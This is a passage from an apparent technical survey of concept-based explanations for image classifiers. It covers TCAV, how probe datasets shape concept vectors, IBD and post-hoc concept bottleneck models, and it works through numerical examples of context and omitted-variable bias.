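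Ramaswamy and colleagues compare only the vectors and don't report TCAV scores. At this layer, the score depends on the sign of $w_k \cdot v_C$. If the class weights $w_k$ pointed in a random direction, two vectors with a similarity of 0.0875 would give the same sign in 53% of cases, compared with 50% for unrelated vectors. Real class weights are not random, and both "bed" vectors may well raise the score for "bedroom". The vectors could therefore disagree much less for concepts closely related to a class than for loosely related ones.

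### How context can separate the vectors

Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the datasets differ. To see how large this effect can be, suppose a layer has only three features. The first responds to sofas, the second to living rooms and the third to pets. In dataset A, sofas usually stand in furnished living rooms. In dataset B, most pictures of sofas are close-ups of pets lying on them.

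Let each feature have a variance of 1 within each group of images and no correlation with the other two. On average, images with a sofa differ from those without one by

$$d_A = (0.5,\ 1.5,\ 0) \qquad d_B = (0.5,\ 0,\ 1.5)$$

If the features are normally distributed, the best linear classifier for each dataset has weights proportional to these differences. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is

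$$\frac{d_A \cdot d_B}{|d_A||d_B|} = \frac{0.25}{2.5} = 0.1$$

which is close to the average that Ramaswamy and colleagues found. A classifier with weights $v$ has an AUC of $\Phi(v \cdot d / (\sqrt{2}|v|))$ on a dataset with mean difference $d$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This gives the following values:

| Vector | AUC on dataset A | AUC on dataset B |
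|---|---|---|
| Learned from A | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Learned from B | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Sofa feature alone, (1, 0, 0) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Each vector does well on its own dataset and barely better than chance on the other. The vector that represents only sofas does equally well on both, but worse than a vector that also uses the context does on its own dataset. A classifier trained to separate the images as accurately as possible will therefore include the context, so a high AUC on the probe dataset doesn't mean that the classifier has isolated the concept.

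As a result, the TCAV scores may contradict each other. Suppose a class score has the gradient (1, 1, −1), so it rises with sofas and living rooms but falls with pets. The derivative is proportional to 0.5 + 1.5 = 2 for the vector from A, and to 0.5 − 1.5 = −1 for the vector from B. If the gradient is the same for every image, the TCAV score for "sofa" is 1 with dataset A and 0 with dataset B. Both results can pass the significance test. If the class score depended only on living rooms, with gradient (0, 1, 0), the TCAV score for "sofa" would still be 1 with dataset A.

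### Two missing controls

Context is a plausible reason for the low similarities, but a shortage of examples could also explain them. A concept with a base rate of 1% has only about 60 positive examples in the Pascal training split, and the classifier has to learn 512 weights from them and the negative examples. Two weight vectors learned from so few positive examples might differ considerably even if the examples came from the same dataset.

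To check how much of the difference between the ADE20K and Pascal vectors comes from sampling error, researchers could split one dataset into two random halves, learn a vector from each, and compute the cosine similarity. If it were also around 0.09, sampling error alone could explain the difference. If it were 0.8, sampling error could explain only a small part of it.

Researchers should also test each classifier on the other dataset. In the sofa example, the AUC falls from 0.87 to 0.54 because the context has changed. But two vectors can have low similarity and still rank images the same way. If two features always rise and fall together, one classifier might rely on the first and another on the second. Their vectors would then be perpendicular, although the classifiers would agree on every image. A penalty on large weights discourages this when two features are identical, but milder forms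 may occur among 512 correlated features.

Even then, the choice of vector could change the explanation. If a class score is the first feature minus the second, its derivative is positive along one vector and negative along the other. In real images the two features change together, so their effects cancel and the score stays the same. A high AUC on the other dataset would therefore show that the classifiers recognise the same concept, but not that TCAV gives the same result for both.

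Ramaswamy and colleagues report neither control. Their results establish that the vectors differ, but not how much of the difference is due to context.

### Layers, related concepts and positions

Even with a suitable probe dataset, a vector may represent something other than the concept it is labelled with. Nicolson and colleagues examined three ways this can happen, using ImageNet and a synthetic dataset called Elements, whose images contain simple shapes with controlled colours, textures and positions. Because they define the classes in Elements themselves, they know which concepts an accurate network has to use.

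Concept vectors in two layers are consistent if adding one to the earlier layer has the same effect as adding the other to the later layer, for every input. The common ReLU operation, which replaces negative values with zero, can make this impossible. Suppose an activation before the ReLU is −1 for one image and 1 for another, and the concept vector adds 2 to both. After the ReLU, the first activation rises from 0 to 1 and the second from 1 to 3. No single vector in the next layer can add 1 for one image and 2 for the other.

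Nicolson and colleagues found that vectors for "striped" from different layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet were more consistent with each other than random vectors were, but not fully consistent. Some error remained even when they searched for the vector with the smallest possible error.

The choice of layer can affect the conclusions. In the last layer tested, "striped" appeared to raise the scores for "tiger" and "leopard", but in earlier layers it had no clear effect. The classifiers for stripes were more than 96% accurate in every layer, so the earlier layers did contain the concept. In a network trained on Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing vectors for several layers, which reveals contradictions but doesn't settle which layer's result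 to trust. Because results can vary by layer, researchers who compare two probe datasets should use the same layer for both, as Ramaswamy and colleagues did.

Nicolson and colleagues call two concepts entangled when the vector for one also points towards the other. They trained networks on three versions of the Elements dataset. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally common, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, their cosine similarity was slightly positive. When every triangle was red and every red shape was a triangle, the vectors were almost as similar as separately learned vectors for the same concept.

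In the version where only triangles were red, "red" had a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the class is defined by stripes and shape alone. The test set had 5,000 images, of which 2,374 contained striped triangles, and the network classified all of these correctly. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the network probably doesn't use colour and that the score for "red" is misleading. The perfect result shows that the network can recognise triangles that aren't red. But red was a sure sign of a triangle in the training data, so the network may have learned to treat it as additional evidence. Testing this would require recolouring a shape and checking whether the class score changes.

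In this experiment, the association was part of the network's own training data. With a borrowed probe dataset, an association can enter the vector even if it doesn't exist in the target data, as in the example with the pets. Nicolson and colleagues suggest comparing the vectors for related concepts. This could reveal that the "sofa" vector from Pascal resembles the one for "cat", if the vocabulary includes "cat". The comparison would miss any kind of context that isn't labelled.

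Entanglement can also produce negative similarities. Each shape in Elements has only one colour, and the vector for "red" pointed away from those for "blue" and "green". A high TCAV score for "red" could therefore also mean that the class score falls when something is blue.

A vector may also depend on where the concept appears in the picture. In a convolutional layer, the activation vector has separate entries for each position. If all the positive examples have stripes on the left, the classifier mainly uses the entries for the left side. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise "striped triangles on the left". The vector for stripes on the left had a high TCAV score, while the score for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from the scores of random vectors.

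To detect this, they compute the length of the part of the vector for each position and display the lengths as a map. An uneven map indicates that the probe images tend to show the concept in a particular place. The vectors that Ramaswamy and colleagues compared can't have separate weights for positions, because each of the 512 features is an average over the whole image. This problem is therefore unlikely to have caused the low similarities between ADE20K and Pascal.

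### Attempts to make the vectors more stable

Recent work has made concept vectors less dependent on chance, but most of it does not address the choice of probe dataset. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied how the vectors vary with the random negative examples. They proved, under mild assumptions, that a vector's variance falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of negative examples. Experiments with images, text, tables and vision-language models agreed with this.

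The variance of the TCAV scores often stopped falling even as the vectors became more stable. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this to images whose derivative is close to zero. A tiny change in the vector can turn such a derivative from positive to negative, which changes the score. They recommend using as many negative examples as possible for a stable vector, but averaging the scores from several smaller runs for a stable TCAV score.

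They also recommend replacing the classifier with the difference of means, a simpler calculation that subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones. It was the most stable option for a given amount of computing time. *ConEx* (2026) uses the same calculation because earlier work found that the resulting vectors were more robust to perturbations than those from classifiers.

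More negative examples make a vector more precise without changing what it represents. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the positive examples fixed in their analysis. As the number of negative examples $N$ grows, the difference of means approaches the positive examples' average activation minus the average activation over the training data. If the positive examples are Pascal's dog pictures, the people and sofas in them still affect the vector, however many random images the researchers add.

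*FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 images per concept. It varied the number of concept images and random images together, and found that in three networks the vectors separated the two well with more than 60 of each. Since it tested the vectors on the same kind of images, the result doesn't show whether they would work on another dataset. In the sofa example, the vectors with the most context would do best on this test.

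In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) identify a different weakness of classifiers. Their weights also depend on signals unrelated to the concept. Suppose one feature is a concept signal plus the image's brightness, and a second is the brightness alone. The best classifier subtracts the second feature from the first, so its weights are (1, −1), although the second feature contains no information about the concept. If a class score rises only with brightness, its derivative in this direction is negative, and TCAV wrongly suggests that the concept counts against the class.

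Pahde and colleagues propose pattern-based vectors, which indicate how the activations change with the concept instead of how best to detect it. In this example, the pattern-based vector is (1, 0), and the derivative is correctly zero. Two datasets may well differ in such unrelated signals, so pattern-based vectors from ADE20K and Pascal might match each other more closely than classifier-based vectors do. However, Wenkmann and Garreau found that the methods they compared gave very similar vectors, so the gain may be small.

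Neither pattern-based vectors nor the difference of means removes context that accompanies the concept. In the sofa example, both methods give the same vectors as the classifiers, (0.5, 1.5, 0) and (0.5, 0, 1.5), so the similarity is still 0.1.

Choosing different examples could help more. If the negative examples were living rooms without sofas in dataset A and pets lying on something else in dataset B, context would no longer distinguish the positive examples from the negative ones. Both datasets would then give the vector (1, 0, 0), which represents sofas and nothing else, although its AUC on these matched examples would be only 0.64. Finding such examples requires knowing which context matters and having labels for it. *ConEx* takes a similar approach, using masked image regions as examples, with regions showing other concepts as the negatives. This may reduce the influence of the surroundings,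 but it can't remove context within the region itself, such as a cat on the sofa.

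## Class predictions written as weighted sums of borrowed concepts

TCAV measures the effect of one concept at a time, but a prediction such as "bedroom" usually depends on several things in the picture. Three methods therefore represent a class prediction as a weighted sum of concepts.

| Method | Terms in the sum | What the weights have to reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Concept labels of the probe images | The network's predictions on the probe images |
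| Interpretable Basis Decomposition | Concept vectors | The weights of a class in the network's final layer |
| Post-hoc concept bottleneck model | Activations projected onto concept vectors | The correct classes of the target images |

### Regression on concept labels

The simplest method, which Ramaswamy and colleagues call the Baseline, doesn't use the network's activations at all:

1. Run the network on the probe images and record the class it predicts for each.
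2. Describe each image $x$ by its concept labels, where $c_j(x)$ is 1 if concept $j$ is present and 0 if not.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the network's class from these labels.

The regression gives class $k$ the score

$$z_k(x) = b_k + \sum_j w_{k,j}\, c_j(x)$$

The fit includes a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty), which keeps the explanation short by setting many weights to exactly zero. In a logistic regression, a concept with weight $w$ multiplies the odds of the class by $e^w$. The formula for "bedroom" gives "bed" a weight of +4.2, so a bed multiplies the odds by about 67 if all other labels stay the same. A coffee table, with a weight of −1.5, divides them by about 4.5.

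Such a formula reproduces fewer of the network's predictions when the classes are finer. *ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to a Places365 ResNet18 with 112 object and part concepts from ADE20K. The formula for distinguishing indoor from outdoor scenes used only six concepts (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) and matched 95.7% of the predictions. For 16 groups of scenes, the formula matched 46.2%, while a new final layer trained on the same images with access to all the activations matched 78.0%. The concept labels therefore leave out much of what the network uses.

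The match rate also varies widely around the 46.2% average. The formula matched 99% of the network's "home/hotel" predictions, but none for seven of the 16 groups. Those seven groups still have weights. For indoor sports and leisure, the only listed concept is "sky", which counts against the group. Someone who sees only the list of important concepts can't tell that the formula never predicts this group.

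### Ten classes and two probe datasets

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested how much the formulas depend on the probe dataset by fitting them for all 365 classes, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal. They list the concepts with the largest weights for ten randomly chosen classes.

| Scene class | Top concepts only with ADE20K | Top concepts only with Pascal | Top concepts with both |
|---|---|---|---|
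| arena/hockey | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road | none |
| auto showroom | light, trade name, floor, wall | stage, grandstand, baby buggy, ground | car |
| bedroom | cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes | bed |
| bow window | seat, cushion, wall, heater | tree, shelves, curtain, cup | windowpane |
| conference room | swivel chair, mic, chair, document | bench, napkin, plate, candle | table |
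| corn field | field, plant, streetlight | tire, dog, water, signboard | sky |
| indoor garage | brush, car, tank, ladder | vending machine, tire, motorbike, floor | bicycle |
| hardware store | shelf, merchandise, pallet, videos | rope, shelves, bottle, pole | box |
| legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | mic, book, paper | none |
| tree farm | hedge, land, path, pole | tent, sheep, mountain, rock | tree |

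The two lists for each class share at most one word, although "shelf" and "shelves" in the hardware store lists mean the same thing. The shared word is often the obvious one, such as "bed" for the bedroom or "tree" for the tree farm. The other words give little information about the class that would hold for both datasets.

A person describing a hockey arena could produce the ADE20K list, but not "plaything" and "road". The Pascal training split has about 6,000 images for 365 classes, or 17 per class on average, and the network probably classifies even fewer as hockey arenas. A few unusual photographs could therefore determine the whole formula.

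Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the cause is differences between the datasets, such as in the base rates of concepts. Dogs are far more common in Pascal than in ADE20K, which could explain why "dog" appears only in Pascal's formula for corn fields. But base rates can't be the whole reason, because "chair" is among the top concepts for the legislative chamber only with ADE20K, although chairs are almost as common in Pascal. The importance of "chair" for this class depends on whether the pictures that the network classifies as legislative chambers contain chairs more often than other pictures do.

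The corn field example suggests another possible reason. With ADE20K, the first concept is "field", which doesn't appear in Pascal's list. If a probe dataset has no label for what the network responds to, or too few examples of it, the regression has to use other concepts.

### A weight for a concept that the network ignores

Suppose a network predicts "corn field" whenever it sees a field and ignores everything else. The probe dataset has a label for dogs but none for fields. Fields appear in 10% of the images, and dogs appear in 50% of the images with a field and 5% of the others. Out of 10,000 images, this gives:

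| | Field | No field | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 500 | 450 | 950 |
| No dog | 500 | 8,550 | 9,050 |

The network predicts "corn field" for 500 of the 950 images with a dog (52.6%) and for 500 of the 9,050 without one (5.5%). A linear regression on "dog" alone gives it a weight equal to the difference, 0.526 − 0.055 = 0.47. A logistic regression gives "dog" a weight of $\ln 19 \approx 2.9$, which is large even compared with the 4.2 for "bed". Yet adding a dog to a picture, or removing one, would never change this network's prediction.

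Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. If the vocabulary included "field", the linear regression would give it a weight of 1 and "dog" a weight of 0. More images wouldn't help, because 0.47 correctly measures how the predictions differ between images with and without dogs.

Even with the same network, the weight changes with how common dogs are in the corn field images and in the others. If only 1% of the field images but 10% of the others contained a dog, the weight would be −0.10, and a dog would seem to be evidence against a corn field. If dogs were equally common in both groups, the weight would be zero.

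The base rate on its own has a smaller effect. If dogs were 24 times rarer both in fields and elsewhere, which is the ratio between Pascal and ADE20K, the linear weight would fall only from 0.47 to 0.43. The L1 penalty makes the base rate more important. It removes a concept from the logistic regression if including it improves the fit too little, and for a single concept, the relevant quantity is its covariance with the prediction:

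$$P(\text{dog and field}) - P(\text{dog})\,P(\text{field}) = 0.05 - 0.095 \times 0.1 = 0.0405$$

With the rarer dogs, the covariance is 0.0017. A penalty of 0.005 per unit of weight would therefore keep "dog" in the first case and remove it in the second. This may partly explain why "dog" appears only in Pascal's formula, although Ramaswamy and colleagues chose the penalty's strength separately for each dataset.

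### Splitting a class vector into concept vectors

The Baseline can't distinguish dogs from fields because it sees only the network's predictions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, start from the network's weights instead. Their method (IBD) works as follows:

1. Learn a vector $q_c$ of length 1 for each of 660 object and part concepts in Broden, using classifiers that detect the concept at individual positions in the last convolutional layer.
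2. Take the vector $w_k$, which contains the final layer's weights for class $k$.
3. Find the concept vector that comes closest to $w_k$ when multiplied by a positive number.
4. Add further concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that most reduces the remaining difference while all coefficients stay positive.
5. Keep whatever remains as the residual, $r$.

The result is a decomposition of the class vector and, for an image with activations $a$, of the class score (apart from a constant):

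$$w_k = \sum_i s_i q_i + r \qquad\qquad w_k \cdot a = \sum_i s_i\,(q_i \cdot a) + r \cdot a$$

For one photograph of a topiary garden, Zhou and colleagues attribute 21.0% of the score to "hedge", 7.6% to "palm", 6.6% to "tail", 5.7% to "brush", 5.2% to "sculpture", 4.5% to "sheep" and 3.4% to "flower". The residual accounts for the remaining 46.0%. A heatmap for each concept shows which parts of the picture contribute to its share.

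Residuals of this size are typical. The mean for a ResNet50 trained on Places365 was 65.9%. This is the share that IBD leaves unexplained, though Ramaswamy and colleagues cite it in *ELUDE* as the share explained. Some of the residual may be due to missing concepts, and some to the rule that coefficients must be positive, which Zhou and colleagues chose because people find negated concepts harder to understand. If a network uses the sky as evidence against indoor scenes, IBD can't express this as a negative weight for "sky".

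Zhou and colleagues call the explanation faithful because the concepts and the residual always add up to the class score. But any other set of vectors would give an equally exact sum, because the residual makes up the difference. Swapping the names "hedge" and "sheep" wouldn't change the sum either. "Sheep" is a good description of 4.5% of the score only if its vector represents sheep.

In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, the concept "airplane" contributed to VGG16's correct prediction of a crosswalk. They take this as a sign that the network may be right for the wrong reasons. But photographs of aeroplanes often show tarmac with painted lines. If the "airplane" vector partly represents those lines, the network may have relied on the road markings, which would be a sensible reason. The decomposition would be the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

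The choice of probe dataset can also determine whether a concept appears at all. In the earlier example with three features, the class weights were (1, 1, −1), and the "sofa" vector pointed towards living rooms in one dataset and pets in the other. The best coefficient for "sofa" alone is 1.26 with the first dataset but −0.63 with the second, so IBD would leave "sofa" out in the second case. IBD trains on outlined regions, which may reduce the influence of context, but each position in a late layer also receives information from its surroundings.

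Crowd workers found IBD's explanations more reasonable on average than Network Dissection's and two kinds of plain heatmap. One worker preferred IBD's explanation of a locker room because it named more of the things usually found there. People giving such ratings favour explanations that fit what they know about the scene, so a correct explanation of a network that relies on something odd would probably score badly.

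### Post-hoc concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict a set of concepts and then use only those predictions to choose the class. Training such a network requires concept labels for the training images. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this requirement by adding the bottleneck to a network that is already trained:

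1. Learn a vector $v_i$ for each concept from 50 images with the concept and 50 without it, which can come from any dataset. Together, these vectors form the concept bank.
2. Run the network on the target images, and project the activations $f(x)$ of each image onto every concept vector, which gives the concept values $p_i(x) = f(x) \cdot v_i / |v_i|^2$.
3. Train a sparse linear classifier to predict the correct class of each target image from these values.

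The third step uses the true classes rather than the network's predictions, so it produces a new classifier built on the old network's activations. Its weights therefore do not explain the original final layer. Only the concept vectors are borrowed; the weights come from target images, which is an advantage over the Baseline because they reflect how the concept values vary in those images. But every image has a value for "dog", whether or not it shows one, and the classifier can use that value as a signal for anything correlated with it.

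Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested six combinations of target dataset and concept bank. CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 contain small photographs from 10 and 100 classes, COCO-Stuff contains everyday scenes, and CUB contains images of birds. HAM10000, ISIC and Derm7pt are collections of skin images. CLIP is a network trained on images and their captions. In the table, accuracy is the share of correct predictions, and mAP (mean average precision) measures how well a classifier ranks images that contain an object above images that don't.

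| Target data | Network | Concept bank | Measure | Original | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | CLIP | Broden | accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR100 | CLIP | Broden | accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff | CLIP | Broden | mAP | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB | trained on CUB | CUB | accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 | trained on HAM10000 | Derm7pt | AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
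| ISIC | trained on HAM10000 | Derm7pt | AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe the bottleneck's performance as comparable to the original's on every dataset except CIFAR100. This understates the drop on CIFAR10, where the error rate doubles from 11.2% to 22.3%, and on ISIC, where the AUC falls by 0.085. On HAM10000 the AUC falls by only 0.016, although the bank has just eight concepts.

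A second linear classifier, which uses all the activations, is trained to recover the lost performance while the first one is kept fixed. The prediction then depends on the sum of the two classifiers' outputs. This recovers between 76% and 94% of the loss. The lowest figure, for ISIC, is uncertain because the standard error of 0.056 is almost as large as the gain of 0.065.

The second classifier makes the concept weights harder to interpret. Suppose the weight for "dog" is +2. Since the value for "dog" is a weighted sum of the activations, the second classifier can contain the same sum multiplied by −2. "Dog" then has no effect on the prediction, but the explanation still gives it a weight of +2. Yuksekgonul and colleagues acknowledge that the net effect of a concept may differ from its weight. They also found that the second classifier rarely changes predictions that the bottleneck makes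 with high confidence. But it raises accuracy on CIFAR100 by 16 percentage points, so it must change at least 16% of the predictions there. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) concludes that the second classifier preserves performance at the expense of faithfulness to the bottleneck.

### Why accuracy doesn't validate the names

A bottleneck's accuracy depends on which directions it preserves, not on their names. Swapping the names of the bank's "snow" and "stripes" vectors would not change any prediction. With enough vectors, even the choice of directions hardly matters. Projecting a network's 512 activations onto 512 linearly independent vectors, even random ones, loses no information, so a linear classifier could do as well on the projections as on the original activations.

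*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tested bottlenecks made of random vectors on CIFAR-100. They became more accurate as the number of vectors grew, and did about as well as the same number of concepts from Broden or from language models. This also casts doubt on higher accuracy as a reason to prefer a larger vocabulary. Yuksekgonul and colleagues raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 52% to 60% by replacing the 170 Broden concepts with 527 concepts that CLIP's text encoder turned into vectors. They attribute the gain to a more expressive bank, but some of it may come from having about three times as many vectors.

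The same 2026 paper compared bottlenecks with the true concepts in the synthetic Elements dataset. Using concept examples from a different distribution reduced the concepts' faithfulness much more than the drop in accuracy suggested. Someone who checks only accuracy could therefore miss the effect of an unsuitable concept bank.

Sensible weights don't prove that the vectors represent the named concepts either. In the HAM10000 bottleneck, "blue-whitish veil", "atypical pigment network" and "irregular streaks" count towards a malignant lesion, as dermatologists would expect, since all three are signs of melanoma. But if these features mostly occur in malignant lesions in Derm7pt, a classifier that separates images with a veil from images without one can partly rely on whatever the network uses to recognise malignancy. All three vectors could then point towards malignancy in general, which would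 produce both the expected weights and a high AUC with only eight concepts.

In *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*, Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues are more optimistic about moving dermatological concepts between datasets. They trained 48 networks on three collections of skin images (BCN20000, HAM10000 and MSK), learned concept vectors from Derm7pt, and computed TCAV scores on each collection. They then combined the scores into one, where 1 means the concepts always affect the diagnosis in the expected direction. Changing the target collection changed the median combined score by at most 0.054, but individual networks' scores changed by as much as 0.238.

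This is good evidence that the scores don't depend much on the target images. It doesn't show that another concept dataset would give the same scores, because all the vectors came from Derm7pt. Some of the stability is also expected, because the vectors come from a layer near the output, where the direction of the gradient may vary little between images.

A better test of the names is to remove a concept and see whether the predictions change as its name implies. Yuksekgonul and colleagues trained bottlenecks on images in which, for example, every table appeared with a dog, and tested them on tables without dogs. They then set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero. With Broden's concepts, such edits improved accuracy in five of ten cases, made no difference in two and reduced it in three. Average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 68.6%, and to 75.0% when they also increased the remaining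 weights to compensate. The second improvement is weaker evidence that the names are accurate, because increasing the other weights may help regardless of which concept is removed.

In a study with concepts from CLIP's text encoder, thirty volunteers chose which concepts to remove, knowing only the concepts' names and the classes. Their choices raised accuracy on the affected class from 62.0% to 71.9%. As a necessary control, the study also removed the same number of concepts at random, which reduced accuracy from 62.0% to 60.4%. The names were therefore informative, but this result doesn't carry over to vectors learned from borrowed images.

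### The sum as a summary

One can defend the Baseline as a summary of the network's behaviour, like a table of averages, that doesn't have to reveal how the network works. In the example with the fields, the network does predict "corn field" 47 percentage points more often for probe images with a dog, as the weight of 0.47 indicates. If someone knows only whether a new image from the same distribution contains a dog, the formula gives the best available estimate of what the network will predict.

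This defence is sound, but it leaves out most of what people want from an explanation. On this reading, the weight doesn't imply that the network responds to dogs or that removing the dog would change the prediction. The weight also doesn't apply to Places365 if dogs and fields occur together at a different rate there. Ramaswamy and colleagues themselves hope future methods will identify causes instead of correlations, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that their own weights may not reflect causal effects.

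A summary must also be accurate and usable. The 46.2% agreement for 16 groups of scenes is low even for images like those used to fit the formula. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether people could use such formulas in a study with 125 participants. Those who received formulas marked which concepts they saw in a photograph, and an interface computed the scores of four classes from their answers. The study used only photographs for which the correct concept labels gave the network's prediction. With eight concepts per explanation, the participants' answers led to that prediction in only 64.8% of cases, because they overlooked many of the concepts. Participants who saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts guessed the prediction correctly in 60.0% of cases and needed less time.

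## When a concept does not occur in the target data

An explanation that uses images from another dataset may name a concept that is not labelled in the target data. The concept may still occur in the target images, or it may be absent from them and stand in for something else. Which of these is the case determines whether the explanation is true of how the network responds to any input, of its predictions on the target data, or of neither.

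| Situation | Example | Claim about the response | Claim about target predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept occurs but has no labels | Beds in Places365 | May be true | May be true |
| The concept is absent, and nothing in the target data activates the unit | A zebra detector left over from earlier training | May be true | False |
| The concept is absent, but something in the target data resembles it | A "zebra" unit that also responds to crosswalks | True but incomplete | False for zebras, may be true for crosswalks |
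| The target data contain what the unit detects, but the vocabulary has no word for it | Microaneurysms, with Broden as the vocabulary | At best partly true | False, and the real reason has no name |

### Concepts that occur but have no labels

Both claims can be true of a concept such as "bed" in Places365, and checking how it relates to the target predictions takes only a few hundred labels. Researchers could take 200 photographs that the network classifies as bedrooms and 200 that it classifies as something else, and mark whether each shows a bed. At one second per photograph, the rate that *What's the Point* implies for a single class, this would take less than seven minutes. The result would show how strongly the presence of a bed is associated with the bedroom prediction in the target data, but not whether the network uses the bed to make that prediction.

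Showing that a concept is absent takes more work. If a share $q$ of the images contains the concept, a random sample of $n$ images contains no example of it with probability $(1-q)^n$. When $q$ is 0.1%, this probability is 5% for a sample of about 3,000 images. Researchers who find no zebra in 3,000 randomly chosen photographs can therefore be fairly confident that zebras appear in less than 0.1% of the dataset, but 0.1% of the Places365 training set is still about 1,800 photographs.

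It is hard to prove that a concept never occurs in the target data, but a claim about one class doesn't require that proof. A random sample of the photographs that the network assigns to the class is enough. If 300 photographs sampled from those it classifies as corn fields contain no dog, dogs probably occur in fewer than 1% of all the photographs it classifies this way and can explain very few of those predictions.

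### Absent concepts and what resembles them

Suppose Places365 contains no zebras, but a unit in the network responds to the zebras in the probe dataset. Training on Places365 alone is unlikely to produce a unit that responds only to zebras. Most convolutional networks pass a unit's output through a ReLU. If the ReLU's output is zero for every training image, the gradients for the unit's incoming and outgoing weights are also zero, so the training images never change these weights.

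A pure zebra detector is more likely to come from earlier training on another dataset. Developers often train a network on ImageNet, which has a zebra class, before they train it on their own images, and some of the original detectors may remain after the second stage. Adding a zebra to a picture would activate such a unit and might change a class score. But the unit contributes nothing to any prediction on the target data, so the claim about those predictions is false.

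In other cases, the unit responds to zebras because they resemble something in the training images, such as the stripes of a crosswalk. If the probe dataset has many zebras and few crosswalks, Network Dissection may label the unit "zebra". The unit does respond to zebras and may well affect predictions on Places365, but that doesn't mean zebras affect those predictions.

This label may lead some people to conclude that the network's predictions depend on zebras. Others may notice that Places365 has no zebras and ignore the unit, although it helps the network recognise crosswalks. Researchers can avoid both mistakes by looking at the target photographs that activate the unit most. If even the highest activations are close to zero, nothing in the target data has the same effect on the unit as a zebra. If they are as high as on the probe images, something does, and the photographs may show what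 it is. The same caution applies to concept vectors, because researchers can compute a derivative for "zebra" on photographs that contain only crosswalks.

### Concepts without a word

A unit may get a substitute label when the vocabulary has no word for what it detects. The label may be partly right about what the unit responds to, if the substitute concept activates the unit a little. The explanation still fails for the target data, because the property that matters there isn't in the vocabulary.

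Methods that don't need a vocabulary can have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of directions, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use it mainly on language models, where it learns its features from a collection of texts, so it may have no feature for something rare in those texts.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that autoencoders trained only on medical text reconstructed a language model's activations better than autoencoders trained on a broad mixture. It also cites earlier work in which broadly trained autoencoders failed to capture how chat models refuse requests. The better reconstruction suggests that the broad autoencoders miss something in medical text, but it doesn't show which concepts they miss.

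### Whether to keep absent concepts

The main argument for keeping absent concepts in an explanation is that they can predict how the network will behave on new inputs. Suppose researchers find, by editing pictures, that a dog raises the corn-field score by 2 on average and a field raises it by 5. Of the target photographs classified as corn fields, 0.1% contain a dog and 95% contain a field. The average contribution of a concept is its effect multiplied by the share of pictures that contain it:

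| Concept | Effect when present | Average contribution in the target data | Average contribution on a farm camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | 5 | 4.75 | 4.75 |
| Dog | 2 | 0.002 | 0.6 |

The last column assumes that 30% of the farm camera's pictures contain a dog and 95% contain a field. Dogs then matter 300 times as much as in the target data, although the network is the same. Someone who plans to use the classifier on the farm would want to know about this effect, which the target data alone would hardly reveal.

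The argument against including absent concepts is that people usually read an explanation as a list of reasons for predictions the network has already made. With Pascal, the Baseline's top concepts for "corn field" include both "sky", which is probably in most of the target photographs, and "dog", which is probably in very few, and the list does not distinguish between them. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using a probe dataset whose distribution is similar to that of the training data, which would remove most absent concepts.

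The effect measured for an absent concept may also fail to generalize to new inputs. Training corrects a network's response to dogs only if dogs occur in the training images. Otherwise, the response may depend heavily on the breed or the background, and an effect measured with dogs on sofas may not apply to dogs in a field.

The argument against keeping the concept is decisive when an explanation is based only on correlations, as this list is. Such an explanation doesn't show that the network responds to dogs at all, so it can't reliably predict what the network will do with the farm camera's pictures either. If researchers have confirmed an effect by editing pictures, it is worth keeping, provided they also report how often the concept occurs in the target data. An entry such as "Dog: +2, present in 0.1% of corn fields" would inform both kinds of reader.

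### One neuron with three apparent meanings

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives the clearest demonstration that a unit's apparent meaning depends on the dataset. The paper studies BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. It uses 624,712 sentences from four collections of text: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

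BERT's final layer produces 768 numbers, each the activation of one neuron, for a marker at the start of each sentence. Bolukbasi and colleagues used these numbers as the sentence's embedding, its position in a 768-dimensional space. To interpret a neuron, they looked at the ten sentences in a corpus that activated it most.

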